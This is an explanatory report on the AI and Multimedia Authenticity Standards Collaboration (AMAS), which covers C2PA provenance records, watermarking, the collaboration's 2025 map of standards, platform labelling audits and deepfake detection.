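# The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS)

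## What the collaboration is, who takes part and how it works

The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS) is an international forum on technical standards for telling where images, video, audio and text came from, and whether someone altered them or made them with artificial intelligence. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the United Nations agency for communication technology), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) lead it. They are the three main international standards bodies, and they work together as the World Standards Cooperation (WSC). AMAS publishes papers, mainly a map of the standards that others have written and advice for governments, but does not write standards itself. It presents its work at a summer workshop in Geneva.

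### Basic terms

A technical standard is an agreed, published specification of how to build, measure or describe something. Organisations called standards bodies develop and publish these specifications. Following a standard is voluntary unless a regulation incorporates it, which makes it legally binding. Authorities enforce regulations, as Tech.eu explained in *Geneva sets standards for trust in the age of AI*.

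*Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards* (Buttle and Parokkil, 2025) defines synthetic media as any content generated or manipulated with AI. Much of it is harmless, such as footage of a film actor made to look younger. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media that can deceive people.

Four techniques come up throughout the collaboration's work. Content provenance is recorded information about where a file came from and how it changed. A watermark is a signal inside the media, usually imperceptible, that software can read later. A fingerprint is a code that software computes from the content and looks up in a database; it adds nothing to the file that could be stripped out. Deepfake detection means estimating, from the content alone, whether the content is synthetic or manipulated. Detection is the only one of the four that works on files nobody prepared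 or registered beforehand, but it gives an estimate rather than a record.

A file is authentic if it comes from its stated source and nobody has altered it since, whether or not it gives a correct picture of the world. A real photograph of an old flood, posted as this morning's news, is authentic but misleading. Buttle and Parokkil call the malicious version malinformation, meaning factual material used out of context to do harm. Synthetic content can also be accurate, as when a synthetic voice reads out a correct weather forecast. The collaboration's founding document is imprecise about this distinction. In it, ITU describes authenticity verification as assessing content's "accuracy and consistency", but a signature or a watermark can't show whether content is accurate.

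### From a workshop to a standing forum

That document, ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024), is the report of a one-day workshop held on 31 May 2024 during ITU's AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. It opens with a forecast, credited only to "experts", that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2025. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation Witness, was more measured at the workshop. He said that the number of observed deepfakes was not yet that high, but that checking each suspicious item took a lot of time and people were also dismissing real footage as fake.

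The workshop concluded that existing detection methods were not always reliable in real situations, especially when a forger used a technique missing from the detector's training data, so developers would have to keep updating them. ITU concluded that secure metadata, watermarks and fingerprints are each too fragile to preserve provenance information alone and should be used together. It called the combination robust enough to keep that information available, but gave no test results. It added that this would depend on signed provenance records working across all devices and platforms, and on the public knowing about them.

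Two other conclusions shaped the later work. Helena Leurent of Consumers International argued that consumers should not be responsible for identifying synthetic content, since they have no detection tools. Tobias Bednarz of the World Intellectual Property Organization spoke about copyright and AI training. Some laws let creators opt out of having their works used for training, but the opt-outs did not yet seem to work in practice, and the panellists thought international standards could help. This partly explains why a forum on authenticity also maps standards for declaring rights.

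By then several groups were already writing specifications for the same problem. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, had a format for signed provenance records. JPEG, the committee behind the image format, was about to publish a framework called JPEG Trust, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, was discussing a third approach. No one was keeping track of them all and explaining them to governments. In the last session, officials of ITU, ISO and IEC agreed with people from C2PA, Adobe and the IETF group to set up a "standards collaboration for AI watermarking, multimedia authenticity, and deepfake detection", a name that has since been shortened.

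The collaboration launched its first two papers at the next workshop, in July 2025. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes one session on each paper and another on fact-checking and deepfake detection. ITU's programme also lists speakers from outside the collaboration's membership, including TikTok, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, the Chinese payments group Ant Group and Uganda's ministry for information technology. Two more papers followed at the July 2026 summit. According to Sala in *Building trust in AI-generated media*, one covers the emerging law on generative AI in different regions and the other updates the technical map. The 2026 workshop also premiered a short film about deepfakes, *Can You Trust?*. Women in AI, a non-profit network, says the film was included to give the technical discussion a visual reference point.

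### Terms of reference and leadership

The rules of the forum are in ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, a five-page document. It sets four objectives:

- to give standards organisations a global forum for dialogue;
- to map the existing technical standards, including those for watermarking, provenance and deepfake detection;
- to identify gaps where new standards are needed;
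- to support government policy and regulation, with attention to privacy, authorship and the rights of owners and consumers.

AMAS divides its work into three pillars. The technical pillar maps standards and looks for gaps. It is also supposed to analyse how ready each standard is and how widely industry has adopted it, send feedback to the standards' developers, and report to the management every month. The communication pillar explains the results to outsiders and organises events. The policy pillar brings governments into the discussion. It is also meant to advocate the use of standards in policy, so AMAS promotes standards as well as mapping them.

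AMAS makes decisions by consensus. A management group with representatives of ITU, ISO, IEC, C2PA, IETF and JPEG leads the collaboration and elects a chair and at least three vice-chairs for renewable two-year terms. The group can also change the terms of reference or close the collaboration.

Alessandra Sala chairs the collaboration. She heads AI and data science at the stock-image company Shutterstock and is president of Women in AI. She still signed as chair in July 2026, about when a first two-year term would have ended if it began soon after the founding. In June 2025 the forum's web page, ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, listed five vice-chairs: Touradj Ebrahimi, a professor at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) who convenes JPEG; Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe; Li Wenyu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology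 (CAICT); Mike Mullane of IEC; and Cindy Parokkil of ISO. Sala, Ebrahimi, Rosenthol and Li had all spoken or moderated at the 2024 workshop.

Ebrahimi and Rosenthol co-lead the technical pillar. At the workshop, Ebrahimi had presented JPEG Trust and Rosenthol had presented the C2PA specification, and both specifications are on the map that their pillar then drew up. This is normal in standards work, since the people who write specifications tend to know them best, but it means that the map was drawn up by insiders. The terms of reference provide for inviting comments from outside bodies but not for independent review.

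ITU was to run the secretariat for the first year, and the role would then rotate annually among the three WSC members. Vijay Mauree of ITU was running it in June 2025, and the papers published that July still gave an ITU address for the secretariat, so the handover had probably not happened a year after the founding.

### Who takes part

The papers come without a complete public register of participants, but the lists the collaboration and its chair have published overlap considerably. The table combines three of these lists, which appear in Sala's *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity* (2025), the technical paper (republished by the Japanese Standards Association as *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*), and the press release that EEJournal carried as *AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration launches two papers* (2025).

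| Type | Named participants |
| --- | --- |
| Standards bodies and industry groups | IEC, ISO, ITU, IETF, JPEG, C2PA, Content Authenticity Initiative |
| Companies | Adobe, Microsoft, Shutterstock, DataTrails (provenance records), Deep Media (deepfake detection) |
| Research institutes | EPFL, Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (Germany), CAICT (China) |
| Civil society | Witness |

No government is listed under its own name, although governments are the main audience for the policy work. The closest is CAICT, which Sala calls a think tank but Biometric Update, in *UN initiative unites standards bodies to tackle global deepfake threat*, describes as a research institute run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. TikTok isn't listed either, although it had a speaker at the 2025 workshop. The lists only give examples, so being absent from them is weak evidence that an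 organization doesn't take part.

The collaboration also includes organizations outside the categories named in its terms of reference. Under those terms, ITU opens participation to representatives of standards bodies and industry consortia in the field, and names no one else. Witness, Deep Media and CAICT are neither standards bodies nor consortia. Practice seems to have followed ITU's earlier workshop report, in which ITU promised to include governments, companies and "other relevant organizations".

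The mismatch is only partial, because the terms also let "other interested Stakeholders and organisations" appoint liaison officers and representatives, which could cover almost anyone. Some company employees also hold posts in standards groups. At the time of the workshop, Andrew Jenks of Microsoft chaired C2PA and Jon Geater of DataTrails co-chaired the IETF working group. The published lists don't show which companies in the table take part in their own right and which take part through a consortium.

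Taking part commits an organisation to very little. The terms invite standards bodies to submit status reports on their own work and encourage them to pass on relevant correspondence from other bodies. Documents for discussion should be circulated at least seven days before the meeting, and late ones need the consent of those present. All participants have equal status in the technical work and can attend remotely, and access to the documents requires only a free ITU account. Nothing in the terms obliges a participant to adopt a standard, label its content or build provenance records into its products, so a company can be listed as a participant without having changed anything it sells. The light terms presumably also make it easier to bring competing groups together.

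### What authority its papers have

Both papers of July 2025 carry the same disclaimer. It states that the secretariats of IEC, ISO and ITU prepared the text, that the views are solely those of the authors, and that they do not necessarily reflect the positions of the three organisations' members. Neither paper went through a formal approval process, and readers should not treat either as an official standard or an endorsement. (The wording is identical to the point that the policy paper's disclaimer describes it as a technical mapping.)

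An ISO or IEC standard gets its standing from a vote of national member bodies, but those bodies did not vote on these papers. Carol Buttle, an adviser to governments, and Cindy Parokkil of ISO wrote the policy paper. They thank AMAS members for their contributions and take responsibility for any errors, so a regulator who cites the paper is citing the two of them. Some of the publicity obscured this. The press release referred to "flagship papers", and Tech.eu ran a headline about Geneva setting standards, though neither paper sets any.

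AMAS also cannot fill gaps in the standards itself. Its terms allow it only to point out a gap, recommend that bodies cooperate and send comments to the developers, although the papers describe it as "driving the development of new standards". ISO, the IETF or some other body must then decide whether to fill the gap under its own procedures. AMAS has a good channel for reaching these bodies because several of them sit in its management group.

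### The Young Researcher Associate Programme

In 2026 the collaboration also began to sponsor tools. Its Young Researcher Associate Programme takes students and early-career researchers for a year. ITU advertised it, on a page titled *AMAS Young Researcher Associate Programme*, to people enrolled in master's, doctoral or MBA courses in fields from cybersecurity to political science. Participation is voluntary. Each associate gets a senior mentor from AMAS and joins monthly online meetings, and any intellectual property stays with the organisation that employs the associate. The plan starts with two months of defining the problem, followed by a phase of "invention", and ends with three months on standardisation.

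The 2026 group split into three teams, whose work Sala describes in *From deepfakes to digital trust*. The social science team built STOP&SCAN, a five-step routine for people who come across a suspicious item. The steps are to stop, check the source, check the content, check its "alignment", and reflect before acting. The routine draws on psychological inoculation, the idea that people resist manipulation better if they have already seen a weakened form of it. It comes with a website, a comic series and a robot mascot.

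AMITO, the technical team's project, is a chatbot that checks suspicious images and videos users forward to it in a messaging app. It chooses which analysis tools to use and examines provenance signals, metadata, signs of manipulation and openly available evidence from other sources. It then replies in plain language with the evidence, the uncertainties, a verdict and advice on what to do next. Sala has it running on Telegram and WhatsApp, and Women in AI has it running on Telegram and Discord.

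Policy-as-Code is an interactive map of national rules on AI-generated content. It colours each jurisdiction by whether it has a law in force, a draft, a voluntary standard or no rule. Users can click on a country to see which rules would apply to a piece of content there. The team also wants to build a machine-readable "compliance passport" that would travel with a file across borders, based on C2PA's provenance records, but has not yet done so.

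Sala reports no evaluation of any of the three. Applications closed on 15 January 2026, according to Opportunities for Africans, a site that advertises such programmes, so the teams had worked for less than six months when they presented in July. The lack of evaluation is most serious for AMITO, because it is already in public use and gives verdicts. Its users would need to know how often it passes a fake or flags a real recording, particularly with material from new generators, where the 2024 workshop found detectors weakest. STOP&SCAN would need a trial of whether people who learn its five-step routine judge real and fake items better than people who don't, because general research on inoculation can't show whether this particular routine works.

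## Signed provenance records and the role of C2PA

C2PA calls its provenance records Content Credentials. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the format in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). C2PA (2024) dates the first full specification to January 2022. The coalition now lists hundreds of members, including camera makers, news agencies, AI companies and social platforms.

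A Content Credential is a signed statement of a file's history. Viewers can use it to check which product made the statement and whether the file has changed since, but not whether the statement is true. Many credentials never reach the viewer.

### How a record works

C2PA (2026) defines the format in version 2.3 of its technical specification. C2PA has since released version 2.4, whose explainer describes the same workflow.

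A record starts with *assertions*, which are statements about the file. A camera might record its model, its GPS location and a thumbnail of the picture. An editing program lists what the user did, such as cropping or resizing, and an AI generator marks the image as the output of a trained model.

One of the assertions contains a *hard binding*, which is a cryptographic hash of the content. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any string of bytes into a number of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same number. The software then lists all the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with a private key. If H is the hash function and x the content:

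- the binding assertion contains H(x);
- the claim contains H(a₁), …, H(aₙ), one hash for each assertion;
- the signature is a function of the claim and the signer's private key.

To check a record, a program verifies the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the claim, and finally recomputes H(x) from the file. If someone has altered a pixel or a line of the edit history, at least one of these checks fails. The record is therefore tamper-evident, but anyone can still delete it entirely.

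The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the record. The specification attributes a claim's "created" assertions to the signer, but not its "gathered" ones. The hash may also cover a GPS position in the photo's ordinary metadata. This makes later changes to the position detectable, but it doesn't mean the signer has said the original position was correct.

### Whose signature counts

Anyone can generate a key and sign a file with it. Programs that verify signatures therefore check the certificate, a document in which a certification authority identifies the key's holder. Secure websites use the same type of certificate.

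The C2PA specification grades records at three levels. A record is *well-formed* if it follows the format. It is *valid* if the signature can also be verified and the certificate was in date and not revoked. It is *trusted* only if the certificate also leads back to an authority on a trust list. Forgers who make their own certificates can in principle produce a valid record but not a trusted one, so an interface that shows the two alike would mislead people.

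C2PA runs the main trust list. For several years products relied on an interim list, and the trade site Kaptur reports that joining it required little more than emailing a certificate. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. The new list comes with a conformance programme, which tests products against the specification and a set of security requirements. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, an approved authority then issues the product a certificate that includes an assurance level, which indicates how much scrutiny the product passed.

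Such a certificate is issued to a piece of hardware or software. Since version 2.0 (January 2024), the core specification has left out the identity of photographers and publishers. They can add their identity through an optional extension, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, which lets a named person or organisation sign selected assertions separately.

Certificates expire, so the software can also request a timestamp from an independent time-stamping authority, which certifies that the signature existed at a given moment. The record can then still be checked after the certificate expires.

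### Edits and lost records

When someone edits the file in a program that supports the format, the program checks the old record and stores it inside a new one as an *ingredient*. It adds a description of the edits, hashes the new content and signs again. Only the newest hash matches the file. The older hashes belong to earlier versions, which the file doesn't normally contain, so a viewer can't recheck them and must rely on the program's note that they matched at the time. If someone cropped the picture in an unsupported tool between signatures, the next signer implicitly attests to the crop as well.

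Records often get lost because tools and platforms that don't support them may drop them when saving a new copy. C2PA's remedy is the *durable* credential. Before publication, the producer stores a copy of the record in an online repository and either embeds an invisible watermark in the picture or computes the picture's fingerprint. Someone who later finds a copy without its record can read the watermark, or recompute the fingerprint, and look up the record.

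The hash in a record recovered this way won't match a resized copy, because resizing changes the file's bytes. Fingerprints are also not unique. The specification therefore forbids using the match that located the record as a hard binding. The viewer gets a sound record of a picture that closely resembles the one on the screen, and would have to compare the two, for instance by looking at the thumbnail. The method also fails if nobody stored the record, if the watermark doesn't survive, or if the viewer's software doesn't search the right repository.

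### A news photograph from camera to platform

Suppose an agency photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the format. The camera stores a key and uses it to sign the file immediately, without an internet connection. A picture editor who receives the original can verify that nobody has changed it since, and that the key belongs to a camera model on the trust list. The editor can't verify who was holding the camera, or whether it was pointed at a flood rather than at a screen showing one.

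The editor crops and lightens the picture in supported software. If the photographer needs protection, the editor can remove the location, and the record will show that something was removed. A reader who opens the exported file can verify that it hasn't changed since export and see the edits the software logged. The reader has to rely on the software's report that the camera's original record was sound. If the agency has added an identity assertion, the reader can also confirm that the agency attached its name to the picture. This is probably the most useful part for most people, because they know news agencies better than camera firmware.

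Then the agency posts the picture on a social platform, which typically shrinks and re-encodes it. That alone breaks the hard binding. A platform with full support would check the incoming record, describe its own changes and sign a new record, so a reader could follow the history back to the camera. If the platform discards the record, the reader has nothing to check unless a watermark or fingerprint leads to a stored copy of the record.

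### What platforms do with the records

The Washington Post tested this last step in October 2025. Its reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file had a Content Credential with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They posted the clip to eight large platforms with the default settings. None of the eight kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube labelled the clip, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. Several of the platforms belong to companies on C2PA's steering committee, which includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

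Two audits by the publication Indicator give a better idea of the failure rate than one clip can. In the first, also in autumn 2025, its staff published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators.

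For the second audit, Indicator posted more than 200 items to the same five platforms, using content made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Some of the remaining failures began before the upload, because Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai service.

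These conditions favoured the platforms, because the items came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, whereas a forger can choose a tool that adds no mark. However, the audits counted visible labels, and a missing label doesn't prove that the platform ignored the record. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data internally without displaying it. All three tests used AI material, so any conclusion about camera photographs is an inference.

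People in the field disagree about the cause. Claire Leibowicz of the non-profit Partnership on AI asked companies to specify what technical obstacles, if any, they face. Brendan Quinn, who runs the press standards body IPTC, thinks the platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority. The audits fit his view better, because four of the five platforms improved from the first audit to the second without a fundamental change to the standard.

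### Three hard cases

When a genuine photograph is posted with a false caption, such as an old flood posted as this morning's news, its signed record remains valid. The signature covers only the file, and the caption is in the post. The record can still help if it includes an independent time-stamp. A time-stamp from two years ago proves that the picture existed then, so it can't be from this morning. The time-stamp doesn't help if the caption is false about who is in the picture or who caused the damage.

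An AI image can also have a valid credential. This usually means the system is working as intended, as with the Sora clip, whose record gave its source. But a viewer who takes the badge to mean "real photograph" will be wrong, and C2PA's explainer makes this mistake easier by describing a badge that signals the asset is "authentic and intact".

It is worse when the credential presents an AI image as a photograph, as happened with Nikon's Z6III camera. In late August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let the camera sign pictures. Eight days later the company confirmed a fault, according to the customer notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera, in multiple-exposure mode, would sign images it had not captured. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he took an AI image of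 a pug flying a plane, converted it to Nikon's raw format, grafted it onto a file from a second camera, and got the result signed and validated.

Nikon suspended the service, but that only stopped new users from installing certificates. It then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, which presumably also affects genuine pictures signed with them. Revocation only works if the checking tool looks for it, and heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reported that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images.

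Horshack got a legitimate Nikon camera to sign an image it shouldn't have, without breaking the cryptography that C2PA's FAQs say a forger would have to break. A signature can't be more reliable than the device that makes it. The conformance programme is supposed to catch weak products before they receive certificates, but Nikon's failure came while the laxer interim list was still open, so it isn't a fair test of the new rules.

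*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young et al., 2026), also treats device security as unfinished. It proposes secure enclaves, isolated parts of a chip that protect sensitive operations from the rest of the device. An enclave that guarded only the key would not have stopped Horshack, who never needed to steal it, so the path from the sensor to the signature would need protection too.

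The remaining case is a genuine photograph with no record. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust such media, and advises against judging a file purely on whether it has a record. A missing record is weak evidence of fakery when most genuine pictures also lack one. Suppose that 97 of every 100 genuine pictures and 99 of every 100 fakes reach viewers without a record. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 99/97, or about 1.02. If better cameras and platforms cut the figure for genuine pictures to 20 in 100, a missing record would multiply the odds by about five. As more people adopt the standard, a genuine picture from an old phone will therefore look more suspicious.

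### Privacy and exclusion

Human rights and privacy groups, including Witness and the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, have raised objections partly because they worry that others might stop believing people who can't produce trusted records, or don't dare to. C2PA replies that the format is optional, that it does not intend to create a two-tier media system, and that the specification is royalty-free and open to non-members.

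The royalty-free licence lets a small software project write records at no cost, but to get a certificate on C2PA's trust list, the project must pass an evaluation, complete the legal paperwork and pay any fee the certification authority charges. Programs that check records can accept other trust lists, and users can add signers they know personally. These options are more useful to a newsroom with regular contributors than to a stranger who films one important event.

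Privacy is a concern because a record of where, when and with what device someone took a picture could expose them. C2PA points out that the core specification doesn't name people and that users can redact assertions. Its explainer gives the example of a human rights organisation that removes a defender's details from footage of police violence before using it as evidence. The specification also "strongly encourages" software makers to let creators control what goes into the record, though this wording doesn't oblige them to.

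Leaving out the signer's name doesn't make them anonymous, because someone could link pictures signed with the same certificate. Microsoft has published a prototype of techniques that would hide the signer's identity while still letting others check the signature, which suggests that the current certificate model doesn't fully protect anonymity.

Durable credentials conflict with privacy. The watermark that helps people recover a record after a careless platform strips it could also expose a photographer who removed the record for safety. A stranger could use the watermark to find the stored copy, including the location, unless the photographer redacted the record before it went into the repository.

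### C2PA's position in the collaboration and at ISO

C2PA writes the specification, runs the trust list and decides which products conform. It also has a seat on the AMAS management group, and its text is the basis of a planned international standard, ISO 22144. The C2PA specification and ISO 22144 are the first two entries in the Japanese Standards Association edition of the AMAS map. Both are titled "Content Credentials", and nothing in either summary shows that they share a source. A regulator who counted entries could mistake them for independent agreement between two bodies.

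ISO 22144 has moved more slowly than planned. In August 2024 C2PA reported sending a draft of version 2.1 to an ISO committee on document formats for the fast track. ASIS&T, the information science association, shared the draft in *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, which explained that the text would go on to publication if the vote was positive. In January 2025 the project page of DIN, the German standards body, *Authenticity of Information*, listed it as a draft international standard. By July 2026 DIN listed it as a committee draft, an earlier stage in ISO's process. The standard was therefore still unpublished and had apparently left the fast track, though the page doesn't give a reason.

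C2PA's several roles add to the concern that insiders drew up the map, because this industry coalition also helps steer AMAS. The usual reply is that AMAS works by consensus and that ISO review opens the text to national bodies that C2PA doesn't control.

The consensus rule stops C2PA from pushing a conclusion through against the others, but it also lets C2PA block one it dislikes, such as a finding that its format has a serious gap. ISO review offers more protection, and the return to the committee draft stage suggests that the review has not been a formality. C2PA also asked the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, to review version 2.1.

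However, ISO's review covers the text of the standard, and C2PA's practical influence comes largely from the trust list. A company could implement ISO 22144 exactly once it is published, and checking tools might still not show its files as trusted because C2PA had not approved the product.

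## The map of standards, including watermarking and deepfake detection

In July 2025, the collaboration published a technical paper, which ITU (2025) announced as *AI and multimedia authenticity standards – Mapping the standardization landscape*. The paper lists 34 numbered entries, starting with C2PA's specification. Each entry gives the publisher, the status and a summary of a few lines, and most also give the types of media. The Japanese Standards Association edition prints the English text beside a translation.

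The paper describes its method in one paragraph. The authors reviewed "known existing standards and specifications" and sorted them into five categories, hoping to see what might still be missing. They give no search terms, cut-off date or rule for what counts as a standard. ITU's report on the 2025 summit refers to "over 35" standards in "six categories", but names only five of the categories. The sixth is probably the "Other" column in the paper's chart, which holds three entries that fit nowhere else.

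### One or two entries from each category

The content provenance category includes PROV, a 2013 data model that describes a history in terms of things, the activities that changed them and whoever was responsible. A newspaper could use it to record that an editor cropped a photograph on Tuesday. PROV has no built-in signature, so readers also need something like C2PA's format to tell an honest history from an invented one.

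About half of the entries fall under trust and authenticity, a broad category for ways to show that content is genuine and unaltered. JPEG Trust (ISO/IEC 21617-1) is the most ambitious of them and the only entry the chart places in all five categories. It separates the evidence about a file from the decision to trust it. A *trust indicator* is information relevant to that decision, and can come from provenance, detection or fact-checking. A *trust profile* sets out the conditions a particular user wants those indicators to meet.

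Suppose a picture has a valid camera signature, an edit log showing that an AI tool removed a lamp post, and a licence for commercial use. It would fail under a news agency's profile that ruled out any AI edit, but pass under an advertising firm's profile that checked only the licence. A single badge can't allow for these different requirements.

However, most people will never write a profile, so whoever supplies the default in a phone or browser will decide for them what counts as trustworthy. Part 2 of the standard could therefore matter more in practice than Part 1. It is a catalogue of ready-made profile pieces for uses such as broadcasting, cameras and AI services, and was still a draft in the 2025 paper. The indicators can also be wrong, so a profile that relies on a detector inherits its errors.

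H.MMAUTH, an ITU draft in the same category, deals with video streams. A hash of the whole file doesn't work for a live broadcast, because people watch it before the file is complete. ITU's *Framework for authentication of multimedia content* (2024) describes a method in which the encoder signs a hash of a specified range of bytes in the stream, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key. The receiver gets that key from an independent source such as a trust centre, because a forger who replaced the video could also replace a key sent with it.

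A companion paper, *Multimedia authentication framework, workflows and procedures* (Sodagar, 2026), covers the signed video's path from the camera to the screen. In the spring 2026 draft, a player can mark part of a stream as "not yet verified" when the data for checking it arrives late, so that a slow connection doesn't look like tampering. The draft also describes *cross-authentication*, which ties picture, sound and subtitles together. Without it, someone could combine genuine footage with a genuine soundtrack from another day, and each would pass its own check.

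Advertisements are harder to handle because inserting one can make the main programme fail verification. When that happens, the draft allows the operator either to write new authentication data for the combined stream or to remove the signal that marks the programme as verifiable. Removing the signal prevents a false alarm, but viewers then can't distinguish a badly inserted advert from an attempt to hide tampering.

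An asset identifier is a code that identifies a piece of content, as an ISBN identifies a book. Software computes the International Standard Content Code (ISO 24138) from the content, so two people with the same file get the same code without consulting a registry. The code is therefore a kind of fingerprint that could link a copy stripped of its metadata to a stored record, though it doesn't show who made the content.

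Rights declarations state what others may do with a work. With the TDM Reservation Protocol, publishers can mark web pages, e-books and PDFs as off limits for text and data mining. Crawlers can ignore this notice, just as they can ignore the older robots.txt file, which lists pages that web crawlers should not visit. The protocol's force therefore depends on the law.

The nine entries in the watermarking category are rather mixed. The Open Binding of Content Identifiers, from the film and television engineers' society SMPTE, attaches an identifier to a soundtrack. IEEE 3152, from the engineering association IEEE, defines marks that people are meant to see or hear, so they know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.

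### Weaknesses of the map and changes since 2025

The paper marks 21 of its 34 entries as published, one as "published, but temporary", nine as in progress and three as initiated. A regulator can therefore cite fewer than two thirds of them as finished texts. These include a 2012 review article about watermarks in medical images, which is not a standard. Among the unfinished entries, the one for Credible Web describes the mission of a discussion group rather than a specification.

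The summaries are also unreliable. Eight of them, on subjects from content codes to copy protection for e-books, end with the same sentence about helping to ensure that content is "properly accounted for and can be easily identified and retrieved". That sentence doesn't fit one of the eight, IEEE P3361, which is a draft method for testing how well watermarks survive, not a retrieval tool. Readers should follow the paper's links to the standards themselves before relying on a summary.

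The paper doesn't test, rank or compare the standards it lists, so it won't help an official choose between them. It also contains no figures on adoption, although the terms of reference expect the technical pillar to study how widely industry uses each standard. It is still useful as a first inventory, since an official who knew only C2PA could learn from it that ITU and JPEG were working on the same problem.

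The lack of a gap list is more serious, because the purpose of the mapping under ITU's terms of reference was to find gaps. The conclusion refers to "existing gaps" without naming one, and calls for harmonising overlapping standards without identifying the overlaps. It also recommends frameworks that work together, decentralised methods for managing provenance, and new watermarks for synthetic media. Readers can find some gaps in the charts. For example, the chart of media types has no column for plain text, and deepfake detection has no category.

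Sala described the July 2026 update as providing a stronger foundation for "global interoperability, implementation, and responsible innovation" but listed no changes in the announcement.

The draft H.MMAUTH was still under study on 7 September 2026, with a target date of 2026. The summary of a study group meeting that July (ITU, 2026) lists it among the drafts that participants updated, and its companion among the papers they agreed. The responsible working party can next put drafts forward for approval on 17 December. The agenda for that meeting doesn't name H.MMAUTH, but it allows for other items that are ready. If H.MMAUTH misses that date, it will probably slip into 2027.

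Sodagar's draft also cites ISO/IEC 26080-1, a media authenticity vocabulary project that isn't on the 2025 map. The definition of authenticity he takes from it requires that content "accurately represents the claimed information or events". This repeats the founding document's confusion of authenticity with accuracy. If the wording stays, a video could pass every check in H.MMAUTH and still not count as authentic under the ISO/IEC definition.

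Others have also started to look for gaps. *SMPTE publishes engineering report on content authenticity* (Priestley, 2026) reports that SMPTE has identified key requirements and made recommendations for further industry collaboration and possible new standards.

### How a watermark works

A simple scheme for images shows how software can hide a signal that people don't notice. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the brightness of each of the n pixels, measured from the picture's average. A secret key generates a pattern w₁, …, wₙ of +1s and −1s that looks random. The software adds a faint copy of the pattern to the picture:

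yᵢ = xᵢ + αwᵢ

Here α is the strength of the mark, small enough that the change is invisible. To read the mark, software that has the key multiplies each pixel by its pattern value and takes the average:

c = (1/n) Σ yᵢwᵢ = α + (1/n) Σ xᵢwᵢ

The pattern contributes exactly α, because every wᵢ² equals 1. The picture contributes very little, because the pluses and minuses mostly cancel. If the brightness values have standard deviation σ, the picture's contribution is typically about σ/√n.

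For a picture of one million pixels with σ = 50 and α = 1, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the remainder is about 0.05. A marked picture scores close to 1 and an unmarked one close to 0, so the software can easily tell them apart.

Storing a message is harder. To store 100 bits, the software could divide the pixels at random into 100 groups of 10,000, adding the pattern in a group to write a 1 and subtracting it to write a 0. The typical remainder in each group rises to 0.5, half the strength of the signal, so the reader would get about two bits in 100 wrong before anyone compressed the file. Designers can add redundant bits to correct such errors, but these take up space. Designers can also shorten the message or strengthen the mark, though a stronger mark eventually becomes visible.

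Many newer systems train neural networks to write and read the mark, but they face the same trade-off. Text needs a different approach because it has no brightness to adjust. A text generator can use the key to favour some words over others that would fit equally well, and anyone with the key can then detect the mark by counting how often the favoured words occur. A short message contains too few words for this to be reliable.

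A watermark is *robust* if software can still read it after the file is compressed, resized or similarly processed. IEEE P3361 is supposed to standardise how to evaluate this. The map doesn't describe the method, but a fair test would need to apply the same operations, at the same strengths, to the same files. It would also need to limit visible damage, since otherwise a developer could score better by using a stronger mark. Testers could then report the bit error rate (the share of message bits the software misreads) or the share of marked files it still recognises.

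The recognition rate means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of unmarked files that the software wrongly labels as marked. A program that labelled every file as marked would recognise 100 per cent of the marked ones. Even a false positive rate of one in a million matters to a large platform, which would mislabel about 100 pictures a day if it checked 100 million unmarked ones.

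A watermark that survives ordinary handling may still be vulnerable to attack. Some people will want to remove a mark from a fake, and others may want to put one on a genuine picture to discredit it. Testing only compression and resizing reveals little about resistance to either attack, so a standard should report that resistance separately. The 2025 paper gives no robustness figures for any watermark, so a government couldn't tell from it whether a particular mark would survive an attack or even a single upload to a social platform.

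### Deepfake detection

The terms of reference include deepfake detection in the mapping. JPEG Trust mentions detection as one source of evidence, but the only entry devoted to it is H.VADS, a draft set of criteria for assessing services that check whether video is authentic. China Telecom, Zhejiang Lab and Zhejiang University proposed the draft in January 2025, according to ITU's *Assessment criteria for video authenticity detection services* (2025). It is not on the lists of drafts that ITU's study group finished, updated or discontinued in July 2026. The group may have completed it earlier, or may not have discussed it then.

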